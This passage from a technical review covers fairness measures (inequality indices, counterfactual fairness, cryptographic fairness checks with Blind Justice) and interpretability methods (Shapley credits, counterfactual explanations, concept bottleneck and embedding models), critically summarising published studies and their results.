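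Speicher and colleagues used the first score in experiments on income data for 44,434 people and records of 5,786 defendants assessed by COMPAS, a commercial tool that US courts use to estimate the risk of reoffending. On the COMPAS data, as they varied the threshold of one standard classifier, its overall unfairness reached about 0.6, while the part between groups of different race and sex never exceeded about 0.01. Some of that contrast follows from how the score is calculated, because averaging over a few large groups removes most individual differences. Dividing people into finer groups can only increase the between-group part.

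More worryingly, they found that the usual remedy, closing a gap between groups, can make a system less fair to individuals, at least by this measure. They trained classifiers to even out the false negative rate between white and non-white defendants. As they tightened this constraint, unfairness among white defendants rose almost steadily, and overall unfairness also rose over part of the range.

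There are good reasons not to use the index as a target. If a bank can't tell 100 loan applicants apart and only ten would repay, refusing them all is right in 90 cases and gives an index of about 0.056, while lending to them all is right in ten cases and gives about 0.012. The second policy counts as fairer because nearly everyone gets an undeserved score of 2, which makes the differences small compared with the mean. Speicher and colleagues prove that accepting everyone minimises the index in cases like this, and that this policy can be arbitrarily less accurate than the best available.

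The index also weights groups by size, which the paper presents as an advantage over simple gaps in rates. In one of its examples, two groups make up 70% and 30% of the people who could suffer a certain error. If the error rates are 80% in the larger group and 60% in the smaller, the between-group index is 0.06, but if the rates are reversed it is 0.04. The same gap therefore counts for less when the minority has the higher error rate, the situation that worries most people who study discrimination.

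### Which information is fair to use

Definitions based on outcomes also ignore how the system reached its decision, which people care about. A defendant may object to a court asking about their parents' arrests even if the answer makes the prediction more accurate and affects all races equally. In *Human Perceptions of Fairness in Algorithmic Decision Making*, Grgić-Hlača, Redmiles and colleagues (2018) asked members of the public about this.

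The main survey had 576 respondents in the United States: 196 experienced workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, and 380 people whom a survey firm had recruited to resemble the census population. They read that judges in Broward County, Florida, were using a computer program to help decide who gets bail. They rated whether it was fair to use each of ten kinds of information from the COMPAS questionnaire, on a seven-point scale where 1 to 3 counts as unfair and 5 to 7 as fair. The Mechanical Turk workers answered as follows.

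| Information about the defendant | Mean rating | Unfair | Fair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current charges | 6.38 | 3% | 95% |
| Own criminal history | 6.37 | 3% | 94% |
| Substance abuse | 4.84 | 24% | 68% |
| Stability of job and housing | 4.49 | 29% | 62% |
| Personality | 3.87 | 44% | 46% |
| Attitudes to crime | 3.63 | 51% | 40% |
| Safety of neighbourhood | 3.14 | 64% | 30% |
| Criminal history of family and friends | 2.78 | 67% | 26% |
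| Social life and free time | 2.70 | 70% | 23% |
| Education and behaviour at school | 2.70 | 71% | 21% |

A majority thought half the items were unfair, though none of them mentions race or sex. The census-like sample ranked the items in a similar order but agreed less.

Grgić-Hlača and colleagues then tried to explain the ratings by eight properties of each item. Respondents judged whether the item was reliable, relevant, private, or under the person's control, and whether it caused the person to breach bail. They also judged whether using the item would create a vicious cycle or hurt a protected group, and whether belonging to such a group caused it. From a respondent's answers, one simple formula could predict whether that person would call an item fair, with 88% accuracy for the online workers and 87% for the others. Respondents seemed to weigh the properties in much the same way, but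 they disagreed about the facts, especially about what causes what.

The two properties closest to discrimination (harming a protected group and resulting from membership in one) did not significantly improve the prediction. Grgić-Hlača and colleagues conclude that researchers have paid too much attention to discrimination and too little to other considerations. The survey only partly supports this, since no respondent had to judge the use of race itself. Respondents also disagreed more about those two properties than about any others, which suggests that many found them hard to assess.

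Public approval isn't enough to make an item fair, either. Nearly everyone accepted the use of charges and criminal history, but these partly reflect where the police choose to look. The online workers were also more liberal and better educated than the country as a whole, and 9% of them were African American. The wider literature is also unrepresentative. *Fairness Perceptions of Algorithmic Decision-Making* (2021) reviewed 39 studies and found that 23 took place in the United States and almost all in Western democracies.

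### Counterfactual fairness

If people disagree about fairness because they disagree about causes, they can write the causes down. *Counterfactual Fairness* (Kusner, Loftus and colleagues, 2017) proposed that a decision is fair to a person if it would have been the same had that person belonged to a different group, with everything that follows from the difference changed as well. The Turing Institute funded the work. Three of the four authors held positions there, and the fourth, Joshua Loftus, did the work as a research fellow there. The authors thank Weller for feedback.

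The definition needs a causal model. This consists of a diagram of what affects what and, for each recorded feature, an equation that works out its value from everything that affects it. Let $A$ be the sensitive attribute, $X$ the other recorded features, and $U$ the background factors that nobody recorded. A predictor $\hat{Y}$ is counterfactually fair if, for a person with features $x$ and attribute $a$,

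$$P(\hat{Y}_{a} = y \mid x, a) = P(\hat{Y}_{a'} = y \mid x, a)$$

for every possible prediction $y$ and every other value $a'$. Here $\hat{Y}_{a'}$ is the prediction that the same person would have received if $A$ had been $a'$. To compute the right-hand side, one first works out from the person's record what their background factors probably are, then changes $A$ in the equations, and finally recalculates everything downstream of it, including the prediction.

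Kusner and colleagues illustrate this with car insurance. Aggressive drivers have more accidents and like red cars. Members of one ethnic group also like red cars but are no more aggressive than anyone else. Suppose a driver's preference for red is $X = A + U$, where $U$ is aggression and $A$ is 1 for members of that group and 0 for others. A driver with $U = 1$ has $X = 2$ inside the group and $X = 1$ outside it. An insurer that sets prices in proportion to $X$ alone charges the driver in the group twice as much, although both are equally aggressive. If the insurer also knows $A$, it can calculate $U = X - A = 1$ for both drivers and charge them the same price. Using ethnicity makes the price fair in this example, but treatment parity would forbid it.

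They also applied the method to 21,790 students at 163 American law schools, predicting first-year grades from earlier grades and an entrance test score. They believed that race and sex affected both the earlier grades and the test score, so neither was safe to use directly. One of their fair models relied on an estimate of the student's underlying knowledge. Another used only the part of a student's grades and test score that could not be predicted from race and sex. Typical prediction errors were 0.918 and 0.929 for the fair models, 0.873 for a model that used everything, and 0.894 for one that left out only race and sex. The fair models' errors were therefore 5 to 6% larger than those of the model that used everything. This is a modest difference, and it may overstate the real loss of accuracy, since the researchers believed that the first-year grades used to measure it were biased too.

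Nobody can observe what a person would have been like with a different race. Kusner and colleagues acknowledge that many different sets of equations fit the same data, even data from experiments, and that the untestable parts of a causal model are conjectures. *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning* (2021) argues that before asking what the predictor would have done, one must choose which imaginary worlds to consider and what makes one of them close to ours. For example, the data don't determine whether a Black applicant's white counterpart has the same parents or the same school, and the verdict on fairness can depend on the answer.

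Another criticism is that counterfactual fairness, for all its complexity, achieves very little. Rosenblatt (2022), in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity*, argues that every counterfactually fair algorithm also satisfies demographic parity, and that an algorithm that satisfies demographic parity can easily be made counterfactually fair. In tests on several datasets, two simple methods beat three existing algorithms for counterfactual fairness on fairness, accuracy and speed. *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations* (2024) rejects the equivalence.

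The two conditions are not identical. A college that admits the best half of one group and the worst half of another satisfies demographic parity, but whether it admits a strong candidate depends entirely on the candidate's group. Rosenblatt addresses this by requiring algorithms to preserve the order of people within each group. This rule may capture much of what the causal definition offers in practice, without the untestable diagram. But it can't show whether a difference between groups came from injustice, which was the reason for bringing in causes.

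### Hidden common causes

The diagram can be wrong because it leaves out something that affects two of the recorded features. A student's family income, for instance, might raise both school grades and test scores. Kilbertus, Ball and colleagues (2019), in *The Sensitivity of Counterfactual Fairness to Unmeasured Confounding*, worked out how much such a hidden common cause could undermine counterfactual fairness. Niki Kilbertus and Philip Ball were at Cambridge, and Weller was a co-author.

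They built a fair predictor from a diagram with no hidden causes. Then they supposed that in truth the leftover parts of two features, the parts that the diagram doesn't explain, had a correlation of $p$. Under that alternative they generated each person's counterfactual record and gave it to the predictor. If the original diagram were correct, the prediction would not move. Their measure of unfairness is the average squared amount by which it does move:

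$$\text{CFU} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(f(\hat{\epsilon}_i) - f(\hat{\epsilon}'_i)\big)^2$$

Here $\hat{\epsilon}_i$ stands for the leftover parts computed from the real record and $\hat{\epsilon}'_i$ for those computed from the counterfactual one. Because $p$ cannot be estimated from the data, the method traces how unfairness grows as $p$ grows, and experts judge how large a $p$ is believable. With more than two features, the method searches for the combination of correlations below a chosen limit that produces the most unfairness.

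On the law school data, unfairness jumped at small correlations, rose slowly between about 0.1 and 0.9, then rose faster near the end of the range. Kilbertus and colleagues suspect that the jump comes from a slight misfit in the model and the final rise from numerical problems, so the slow rise in the middle is the informative part. A 2014 survey of National Health Service staff gave a similar curve. The task was to predict people's health from their satisfaction with their job, manager and organisation, with race as the sensitive attribute.

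In both cases the fair predictor scored lower for unfairness than two ordinary ones, one that used every feature and one that left out only race. Kilbertus and colleagues take this as evidence that counterfactual fairness is worth having even when hidden causes are strong. The evidence is weaker than it looks because they scored the fair predictor by how much its predictions changed when race changed, but scored the ordinary ones by how far their predictions were from the fair predictor's. The method also assumes that the arrows in the diagram are correct, and gives no warning if one is in the wrong place.

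### Why checking needs the sensitive data

Almost every definition so far is difficult to apply in practice because it requires knowing each person's race. Without that information, nobody can compare acceptance rates by race or compute the between-group part of the inequality index, and an insurer can't calculate $U$. Treatment parity is the exception, since a company can meet it by never asking about race, but then the company can't find out whether its postcodes or driving records are standing in for race.

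Many companies don't hold this information. Customers may not want to give their ethnicity to a lender that could misuse it or lose it in a data breach. Under European data protection law, a company can't rely on its "legitimate interests" to process several sensitive attributes, as it could for ordinary data, and often needs explicit consent. One proposal is to let a trusted third party hold the attributes and do the checking, but customers would have to trust another organisation, and the company would have to show its model to that third party.

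### Blind Justice

Kilbertus, Gascón and colleagues (2018), in *Blind Justice*, found a way to check models for fairness without anyone seeing the sensitive attributes. They used secure multi-party computation, a branch of cryptography that lets two parties compute a result from their combined secrets while learning only the result. In the standard example, two millionaires find out which of them is richer without disclosing their wealth.

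The parties are a company and a regulator. The fairness rule, a relaxed form of impact parity, requires the lower group's acceptance rate to be at least $p$% of the higher group's. A decision rule that accepted 50 of 100 applicants from one group and 45 of 100 from the other would pass for any $p$ up to 90.

1. Each user splits their sensitive attribute into two numbers. They pick a random number $r$, send it to the regulator, and send $z - r$ to the company. Either number alone looks random.
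2. To check a finished model, the regulator also receives the users' ordinary data, and the company supplies the model in protected form. The two run a joint computation that reveals only whether the model passes. The regulator never learns the model, and the company never learns anyone's attribute.
3. If the model passes, the same computation gives the regulator a digital fingerprint of it, from which nobody can reconstruct the model.
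4. If someone later gets a refusal and suspects that the company has swapped models, they can ask the regulator to investigate. A further joint computation checks the company's model against the fingerprint and recalculates the decision.

A toy version shows why the splitting works. Suppose the company has accepted three people whose attributes are 1, 0 and 1, and all arithmetic wraps around at 10, so −6 becomes 4. The three people pick 7, 3 and 5 at random and send these to the regulator, and they send $1 - 7 = 4$, $0 - 3 = 7$ and $1 - 5 = 6$ to the company. The company's numbers add up to 7 and the regulator's to 5. Together these make 2, the number of accepted people in the group, but neither side knows which two. The real protocol uses numbers up to $2^{64}$ and hides even such subtotals.

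Training a fair model this way is harder than checking one. The company has the ordinary data in this case, and the two parties adjust the model's parameters $\theta$ together, step by step, subject to

$$\left|\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(z_i - \bar{z})\,\theta^{\top}x_i\right| \le c.$$

This keeps the model's score $\theta^{\top}x_i$ from rising or falling much with the sensitive attribute. It stands in for the acceptance-rate rule, which is awkward to optimise directly. Floating-point arithmetic is far too slow under encryption, so Kilbertus and colleagues used fixed-point numbers and replaced the curve that turns scores into probabilities with straight line segments.

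On a laptop, checking took less than a second for each of five real datasets. Training took from one minute with 512 examples to 111 minutes with 65,536, excluding some one-time preparation. That is at least thousands of times slower than normal training, but it could be fast enough for a lender that retrains its model every month. The chosen method's accuracy stayed within 4 percentage points of that of a standard unencrypted one. The COMPAS data were the most difficult. They contained seven sensitive attributes, one of which applied to only ten people in the training set, and under tight constraints the classifier tended to give everyone the unfavourable answer.

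The privacy guarantee holds only if the company and the regulator do not collude, because they could combine their two numbers to read everyone's attribute. The proof also assumes that both follow the protocol, even if they try to learn more from what they see. One of them does see the ordinary data, which may reveal the attribute because other features can stand in for race. Keeping that data secret too would only double the computation, but the company could then no longer search its data for errors.

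Fairness is less secure than privacy in this scheme. Users can lie about their attributes. A company that swaps its model gets caught only if the swap changes someone's decision and that person complains, and most people who are refused a loan have no reason to suspect a swap. A certificate also covers only one chosen rule on one set of people, so a bank whose customers change would need a new certificate.

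*Fairness Without Demographic Data* (2023), by Ashurst and Weller, surveys the wider field. The Turing Institute also held workshops on data protection, AI and fairness in 2021 and 2022 with the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator. Using the *Blind Justice* protocol in practice would require a public body like the ICO, with the staff to run it and the authority to make companies take part.

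### Faces, text and recent work

Most of these methods were designed for tables of personal records, where a developer can at least delete the column for race or sex. Hatice Gunes, however, works on machines that recognise facial expressions. A photograph of a face usually shows the person's sex and often suggests their ethnicity, so treatment parity has no obvious meaning. A developer can still compare error rates between groups if the photographs are labelled with sex and ethnicity. But the "correct" expression is normally somebody's opinion of what a face shows. If labellers see anger more readily in some groups' faces, a system could match their labels equally well for every group and still be biased.

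The formulas above compare predictions or decisions, so they can't be applied to a language model's free text until someone gives the model a definite task, such as ranking job applicants.

Weller's group seems to have moved on from fairness. None of the 2025 and 2026 papers that Weller lists has fairness in its title. The latest that do are from 2023. They include Confidential-PROFITT, a cryptographic proof of fair training that follows on from *Blind Justice*, and work on certificates of individual fairness.

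## Explaining what a model does

When a bank's model turns down a loan application, the applicant usually wants to know why. Most explanation methods that organisations use are local, meaning they explain one decision at a time. Feature importance scores how much each piece of information about the applicant contributed to the result. A counterfactual explanation describes a small change to the application that would have reversed the result. Researchers can also look for influential examples, which are the cases in the training data that most affected the result.

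All of these start from a trained model. Jamnik, Weller and their colleagues have also worked on concept-based models, whose designers choose the terms that explanations will use before training the model.

### Feature importance

Suppose a model scores loan applications using only income and repayment record. It outputs 0 with neither, 10 with income alone, 20 with repayment record alone, and 40 with both. The credit for the 40 then has to be divided between the two inputs. In 1953, Lloyd Shapley solved the general problem of dividing a game's winnings among its players. His method adds the players one at a time, credits each with the resulting increase in winnings, and averages each player's credit over every possible order.

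| Order | Credit to income | Credit to repayment record |
|---|---|---|
| Income first | 10 | 40 − 10 = 30 |
| Repayment record first | 40 − 20 = 20 | 20 |
| Average | 15 | 25 |

Income is worth 10 by itself and the repayment record 20. The other 10 appears only when the model has both, and the averaging splits it evenly. With $d$ features, the credit for feature $i$ is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \not\ni i} \frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big].$$

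Here $v(S)$ is the output when the model has only the features in the set $S$, and the fraction is the share of orderings of the features in which exactly those in $S$ come before $i$. The credits add up to the difference between the output with every feature and the output with none.

Most models need a value for every input, so calculating $v(S)$ for a set without income requires a stand-in for income, such as the average, and different stand-ins give different credits. The number of sets also doubles with each extra feature, so thirty features have more than a billion sets. In practice, software estimates the credits from a sample of the sets or by fitting a simpler formula.

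For images, a common alternative is to measure how sensitive the output is to a tiny change in each pixel and show this as a heat map over the picture. This is quick, but Bhatt, Xiang and colleagues object in *Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment* (2020) that a tiny change to one input may be impossible in reality, and that the map can't show whether the model has captured cause and effect.

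### Counterfactual explanations and influential examples

"Had your income been $5,000 higher, you would have got the loan" is a counterfactual explanation. To find one for a case $x$, a program searches for the nearest case $c$ that the model $f$ treats differently:

$$\min_{c}\; d(x, c) \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(c) \neq f(x).$$

Which case is nearest depends on the distance $d$. If an applicant could get the loan by earning $5,000 more or by closing two credit cards, the nearer option can change with the units used. The nearest case may also be impossible to reach, such as the same applicant ten years younger, so designers usually restrict which features may change.

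Counterfactual fairness uses the word "counterfactual" differently, because it traces the effects of a change through a causal model, while the search above only edits the inputs. For example, an applicant who takes the advice and moves to a better-paid job also resets their time with their current employer, which the model may count too.

Finding influential examples exactly would mean removing each training example in turn and training the model again. Influence functions estimate the effect without retraining:

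$$I(z, x) = -\,\nabla_\theta \ell(x)^{\top}\, H^{-1}\, \nabla_\theta \ell(z).$$

The last term measures how the loss on the training example $z$ changes with each parameter. $H$, the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss, is used to convert extra weight on $z$ into a shift in the parameters. The first term converts that shift into a change in the loss on the case $x$. A negative result means that more weight on $z$ would make the model more accurate on $x$. $H$ has a row and a column for every parameter, so it has a trillion entries for a model with a million parameters.

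### Who gets the explanations

Bhatt and Weller worked with the Partnership on AI, a non-profit that develops good practice for AI, and with several companies to find out how organisations used these methods. Bhatt and colleagues interviewed about 50 people from about 30 organisations, in two groups.

The first group was about twenty data scientists in technology and finance whose teams did not yet use explanation tools. Fiddler Labs, an explainability company, led hour-long interviews with them. The data scientists most wanted help with debugging. They also wanted warnings when incoming data drifted from the training data, reasons to give customers and regulators, and evidence for the internal audits that financial firms must carry out.

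The second group, about thirty people at about twenty organisations, described what their organisations had done. About a third were executives, half were research scientists or engineers, and the rest were professors who had advised companies. Bhatt and colleagues tabulated eight of the uses the group reported.

| Who got the explanation | What the model dealt with | Method | How the organisation judged it |
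|---|---|---|---|
| Loan officers | Whether borrowers would repay | Feature importance | Completeness |
| Risk analysts | Risks for an insurer | Feature importance | Completeness |
| Moderators | Reviews written in bad faith | Feature importance | Completeness |
| Engineers | How to distribute cash | Feature importance | Sensitivity |
| Engineers | Smiles on faces | Feature importance | Faithfulness |
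| Engineers in quality assurance | Whether posts were positive or negative | Feature importance | Size of change |
| Engineers | Access to Medicare | Counterfactual | Size of change |
| Engineers in quality assurance | Objects in uploaded images | Smallest change that fools the model | Size of change |

Engineers received the explanation in five of the eight cases, and the person affected by the decision received it in none. The study's main finding is that organisations overwhelmingly used local explanations to check models before release, and rarely to inform anyone outside. The study calls the people left out "end users", a term it uses loosely. In the abstract, the term means people affected by the model, but a later definition includes anyone who makes a decision based on the output. By that definition, the loan officers, risk analysts and moderators were end users who did get explanations.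 The finding is therefore better supported for loan applicants than for loan officers.

In the last column of the table, completeness means that the credits add up to the output. Shapley credits do so by construction, so passing this test is very little evidence that an explanation is good. Only the smile detector's engineers checked for faithfulness.

One firm explained credit models for banks using Shapley credits. Risk analysts reviewed the credits before launch to check whether the model relied on the same features as a person would. Customer support staff could also use them to make statements such as "55% of the decision was decided by your age". The firm didn't show the explanations to customers directly, though it hoped to one day. It isn't clear that customers would have gained much from such a statement, since they can't change their age, and it would be more useful to a lawyer.

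The methods were more useful to engineers. A company that analysed video of drivers' faces trained one model to detect smiles and another to detect raised cheeks. Heat maps showed that the cheek detector relied on the mouth, because people tend to raise their cheeks when they smile. The company could check one video this way but not 100 million frames, since averaging heat maps over different pictures gives a meaningless result.

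Explanations based on influential training examples worked worst. More than half the organisations favoured influence functions for finding these examples, but only one, in insurance, had deployed the technique. It wanted to show drivers how it priced similar drivers. The calculation was too slow, and when it finished, it mostly picked out the same few outliers for everyone.

Bhatt and colleagues give several reasons why explanations stayed inside the organisation. Some took too long to compute while a customer waited. Plausible counterfactuals were hard to find. Three organisations worried that explanations would leak information about the model or its training data. Many explanations also reflected accidental patterns in the data, so organisations wanted an expert to vet them first. They generally treated the expert's judgment as the correct answer, and the credit firm disliked LIME, a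 rival to Shapley values, partly because its explanations went against intuition. LIME's results can also vary from run to run, which is a better reason to dislike it. Choosing a method by intuition is risky because if a model decides for strange reasons, a faithful explanation should look strange too. An organisation that prefers intuitive explanations may end up with ones that are reassuring but unfaithful.

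In *You shouldn't trust me* (2020), Dimanov, Bhatt, Jamnik and Weller found that explanation methods can fail to reveal a model's unfairness. An auditor still has to compare decisions and error rates between groups directly.

The sample limits what the interviews can support. Most organisations in the second group belonged to the Partnership on AI, whose members had probably thought about explanation more than most companies, so explanations may have reached outsiders even less often elsewhere. The interviewers also spoke mainly to engineers, scientists and executives, who know best what happens inside their own organisations, and the eight cases are selected examples without an overall count. The study appeared in January 2020, before chatbots were in wide use, so it can't show how organisations use explanations in 2026. Weller and Bhatt addressed outside audiences the same year in a workshop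 paper, *Machine Learning Explainability for External Stakeholders*. Weller also co-wrote *Documenting Deployment with Fabric* (2025), which presents a repository of real-world AI systems and how organisations govern them. Such a repository would be a good place to test whether explanations still rarely reach outsiders.

### Concept bottlenecks

A heat map shows where on a knee x-ray a model found something, but a radiologist would rather know what it found. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020), from Stanford and Google, revived an older idea for showing this. The first part of the model, $g$, predicts a list of named features, or concepts, such as a bone spur or a narrow joint space. The second part, $f$, uses only those predictions to grade the arthritis. The concepts are the bottleneck because all the information $f$ gets from the x-ray passes through them.

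Training requires examples with labels for the concepts as well as for the final answer. Joint training adjusts both parts together to minimise

$$\sum_i \Big[\, \ell\big(f(g(x_i)),\, y_i\big) + \lambda \sum_j \ell\big(g_j(x_i),\, c_{ij}\big) \Big],$$

where $c_{ij}$ is the true value of concept $j$ in example $i$, and $\lambda$ sets how much the concepts matter compared with the answer. In independent training, each part learns separately from true labels. Sequential training fits $g$ first and then trains $f$ on its predictions, mistakes included.

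A person can correct a concept and see the answer change. Suppose $f$ computes severity as the joint-space score plus twice the bone-spur score, and $g$ has predicted 1 for joint space and 0.9 for bone spurs. The severity is $1 + 2 \times 0.9 = 2.8$. If a radiologist notices that the "spur" is a flaw in the image and sets that score to 0, the severity falls to 1. A real $f$ is more complicated, but the correction works the same way.

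Koh and colleagues tested the design on 36,369 knee x-rays, graded from 0 to 3, using ten concepts. They also tested it on 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species, using 112 concepts such as wing colour.

| Model | Typical error in knee grade | Birds misidentified |
|---|---|---|
| Standard network | 0.441 | 17.5% |
| Joint bottleneck | 0.418 | 19.9% |
| Sequential bottleneck | 0.418 | 24.3% |
| Independent bottleneck | 0.435 | 24.0% |

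The bottleneck did not make predictions worse on the x-rays and made them modestly worse on the birds. On the x-rays, a sequential model trained on a quarter of the data did about as well as a standard network trained on all of it. Correcting two concepts reduced the typical error in the knee grade from over 0.4 to about 0.3. These corrections came from a program that looked up the true values in the dataset, not from a radiologist, so they amount to those of an expert who never makes a mistake. Correcting a model with a very small $\lambda$, whose concepts had drifted from their labels, made its grades slightly worse.

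Koh and colleagues also tested how much models rely on backgrounds, as the husky classifier did when it learned to detect snow. They pasted each bird species onto its own kind of background for training, then switched the backgrounds for the test. The standard network got 62.7% of the birds wrong and the joint bottleneck 48.2%. Many species share a concept such as black wings, so it appears against many backgrounds and the model is less likely to associate it with any one of them. Concepts helped here, but an error rate of nearly half is still high, and the researchers don't expect an arbitrary list of concepts to give the same protection.

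### Does the model learn the named concept?

A year later, Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues at Cambridge, including Bhatt, Jamnik and Weller, questioned whether the bottleneck limits the information that reaches the final prediction, as its name suggests. In *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (2021), they trained knee models with just one concept each. Such a model should predict the grade badly, because a single concept carries little information about it. For comparison, they gave a "concept oracle" the true value of that concept.

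With the tenth concept alone, the oracle's typical error was 0.80, but the joint model's was 0.44, almost as low as its 0.42 with all ten. The joint model beat the oracle on all ten concepts. The oracle uses the true concept values, so the joint model must have passed other information about the x-ray through the same channel. This is possible because a concept such as a bone spur can take only a few values, while the model stores it as a number with many decimal places. Researchers call this leakage. It undermines the explanation, since a person who reads "bone spur: 0.83" doesn't know what other information the number contains.

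Independent training largely avoids the problem, because $f$ is never trained on the predicted numbers. With the tenth concept its error was 0.79, close to the oracle's. Margeloiu and colleagues concluded that independent training may be the only version that works as intended. In the earlier experiments it also gained the most when a person corrected all ten concepts. However, it is less accurate without corrections, most visibly on the birds.

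Their other test, which used heat maps to see which parts of a photograph each concept depended on, is less convincing. The map for "wing pattern" covered the whole bird, and the map for "leg colour" missed the leg. Either the models had learned the wrong thing or the heat maps were misleading, and the researchers admit that existing methods may be unsuitable. The bird data are also part of the problem. Koh and colleagues had given every bird of a species the same concept labels, so a model could get "leg colour" right by recognising the species from its head. *Can we Constrain Concept Bottleneck Models to Learn Semantically Meaningful Input Features?* (2024) supports this explanation, reporting that models link concepts to the right parts of an image when the data make the link clear, for instance when concepts don't always occur together.

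However, better data wouldn't stop leakage. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) addresses the problem that an internal number can be good enough to predict its concept and still contain much more information. It proposes the Minimal CBM, which adds a predictor from the concept back to the internal number. If the concept is enough to reconstruct the number, the number can contain little else.

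### Concept embeddings

Jamnik and Weller's next project gave each concept more room. A list of concepts is rarely complete, and an ordinary bottleneck then has to choose between predicting the concepts well and getting the answer right. Espinosa Zarlenga, Barbiero and colleagues (2022), in *Concept Embedding Models*, replaced the single number for each concept with a vector, a list of numbers (16 in the image experiments). From each input, the model computes an "on" vector $\mathbf{c}^+$ and an "off" vector $\mathbf{c}^-$ for the concept, along with the probability $p$ that the concept is present. It then mixes the vectors:

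$$\mathbf{c} = p\,\mathbf{c}^{+} + (1-p)\,\mathbf{c}^{-}.$$

Suppose that the "on" vector is $(4, 0)$, the "off" vector is $(0, 2)$ and $p = 0.1$. The mixture is then $(0.4, 1.8)$. An expert who can see that the concept is present sets $p$ to 1, which changes the vector to $(4, 0)$. During training, the program makes such corrections at random a quarter of the time, so that the final stage learns to handle them.

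| Accuracy | Network without concepts | Ordinary bottleneck | Concept embeddings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bird species | 73.4% | 73.0% | 77.1% |
| Celebrity faces | 26.8% | 25.1% | 30.6% |
| Direction of two arrows | 97.6% | 48.2% | 97.1% |

The face task has 256 classes defined by eight attributes, but the models got labels for only six of the attributes, so low scores are expected. The bird scores aren't comparable with those of Koh and colleagues, who used a different network.

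In the arrows task, the model must say whether two random arrows point within 90 degrees of each other. The two concepts record only which side of a fixed line each arrow falls on. Two arrows on the same side are within 90 degrees of each other three times out of four, so somebody who knew both concepts perfectly could get about 75% right. The embedding model got 97%. The extra accuracy must come from information in the vectors that the concept labels don't contain. This is the leakage that Margeloiu and colleagues criticised, and although it makes the model more accurate here, a user who sees only the two concept probabilities gets an incomplete explanation.

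Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues argue that the vectors nevertheless represent their concepts well. Their evidence is a new measure of whether examples with similar vectors share a concept label. On the birds, the embeddings scored 86, the ordinary bottleneck 81, and the network without concepts 82, although that network had never seen a concept label. They suggest this is because many bird concepts belong to particular species, so a network that separates species will also separate concepts. If so, a high score on the birds is weak evidence that a model represents the concepts themselves. The faces are a better test, and on them the embeddings scored 79, against 76 and 72 for the other two models.

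Corrections, again simulated from the true labels, raised accuracy on both image tasks. The embeddings tolerated a few wrong corrections, perhaps because even the wrong vector carries useful information about the image, while ordinary bottlenecks were quickly damaged by them. On the birds, where the list of concepts was complete, ordinary bottlenecks other than the sequential kind tended to gain more from correct corrections than the embeddings did. The embeddings did better on the faces, where the list was incomplete. An organisation with a full list of concepts and reliable experts might therefore prefer the simpler model.

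### Models trained to receive help

An expert has limited time, and some corrections help more than others. Espinosa Zarlenga, Weller and colleagues (2023), in *Learning to Receive Help*, trained embedding models to respond well to corrections and to select which concept a person should check next.

At each training step, the program corrects some concepts at random and then makes up to six more corrections, one at a time. A small additional network picks them. It learns by imitating the choice that would most raise the probability of the right answer, which the program can work out because the training data include that answer. The loss on the final answer combines the errors before and after these $T$ corrections:

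$$\frac{\ell_{\text{before}} + \gamma^{T}\,\ell_{\text{after}}}{1 + \gamma^{T}}, \qquad \gamma = 1.1.$$

After six corrections, $\gamma^T$ is about 1.77, so an error that survives all that help costs 77% more than an error made without it.

Without corrections, the new models classified 78.0% of the birds correctly, against 79.0% for plain embeddings, and 38.1% of the faces, against 31.0%. Correcting about a quarter of the concepts, chosen at random, improved their accuracy on these tasks by around 10%. After many corrections, choosing concepts at random helped the new models more than choosing them with knowledge of the right answer helped the old ones. This suggests that most of the gain came from training the model to use corrections, rather than from choosing the right concepts to correct.

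Each pass through the training data took about 60% longer, and the new models leaked more than either earlier kind. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues suggest that leakage may be a healthy by-product of richer concepts, but say that its consequences need more study. Training the models with more emphasis on benefiting from a few corrections made their concept predictions less accurate, which is a bad trade-off if the concepts are supposed to be the explanation. A model that responds strongly to corrections is also strongly affected by wrong or malicious ones.

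The corrections again came from the dataset. Real experts hesitate and disagree, and Weller and colleagues studied this problem the same year in *Human Uncertainty in Concept-Based AI Systems*. The 2022 and 2023 tests of concept embeddings used birds, faces, handwritten digits and artificial puzzles, so the case for using the embeddings in hospitals rests mostly on analogy with the knee x-rays in the original study.

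### Unfamiliar inputs

Leakage can make human corrections less effective on poor-quality images, where they should be most useful. A radiologist, for example, may still be able to make out a bone spur in a blurred x-ray. In *Avoiding Leakage Poisoning*, Espinosa Zarlenga, Dominici and colleagues (2025) added noise to bird photographs and then corrected the concepts. The ordinary bottleneck recovered completely, because once a person has supplied every concept, its final stage receives the same numbers whether the picture is clean or noisy. The embedding model remained much less accurate on the noisy pictures even after every concept was corrected. It computes its "on" and "off" vectors from the picture, so choosing the right vector doesn't remove the noise inside it.

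Their solution, MixCEM, builds each vector from a fixed part, the same for every input, and a part $r(x)$ that depends on the input:

$$\mathbf{c}^{\pm} = \bar{\mathbf{c}}^{\pm} + \big(1 - H(p)\big)\, r^{\pm}(x).$$

$H(p)$ measures how uncertain the model is about the concept. It is 1 at $p = 0.5$, which removes the input-dependent part, and about 0.08 at $p = 0.99$, which leaves 92% of it. The model thus uses the extra information on familiar pictures and falls back on the fixed vectors when it is unsure. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues report better accuracy than strong rival models on both familiar and unfamiliar inputs, with and without corrections. The method relies on the model being less certain about unfamiliar inputs. The model was less certain about the noisy bird pictures, and the researchers adjust the probabilities after training to make them more realistic, but if an input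 produced confident mistakes, most of the input-dependent part would remain. Research on robustness to noise also uses stricter tests than these.

### Unlabelled concepts and mechanistic interpretability

All these models need people to label the concepts, which is expensive. In *Hierarchical Concept-based Interpretable Models*, Hill, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026) start with a few broad labels and look for finer concepts inside the trained model. A model trained only with the label "contains vegetables" may still represent pictures with onions differently from pictures with carrots.

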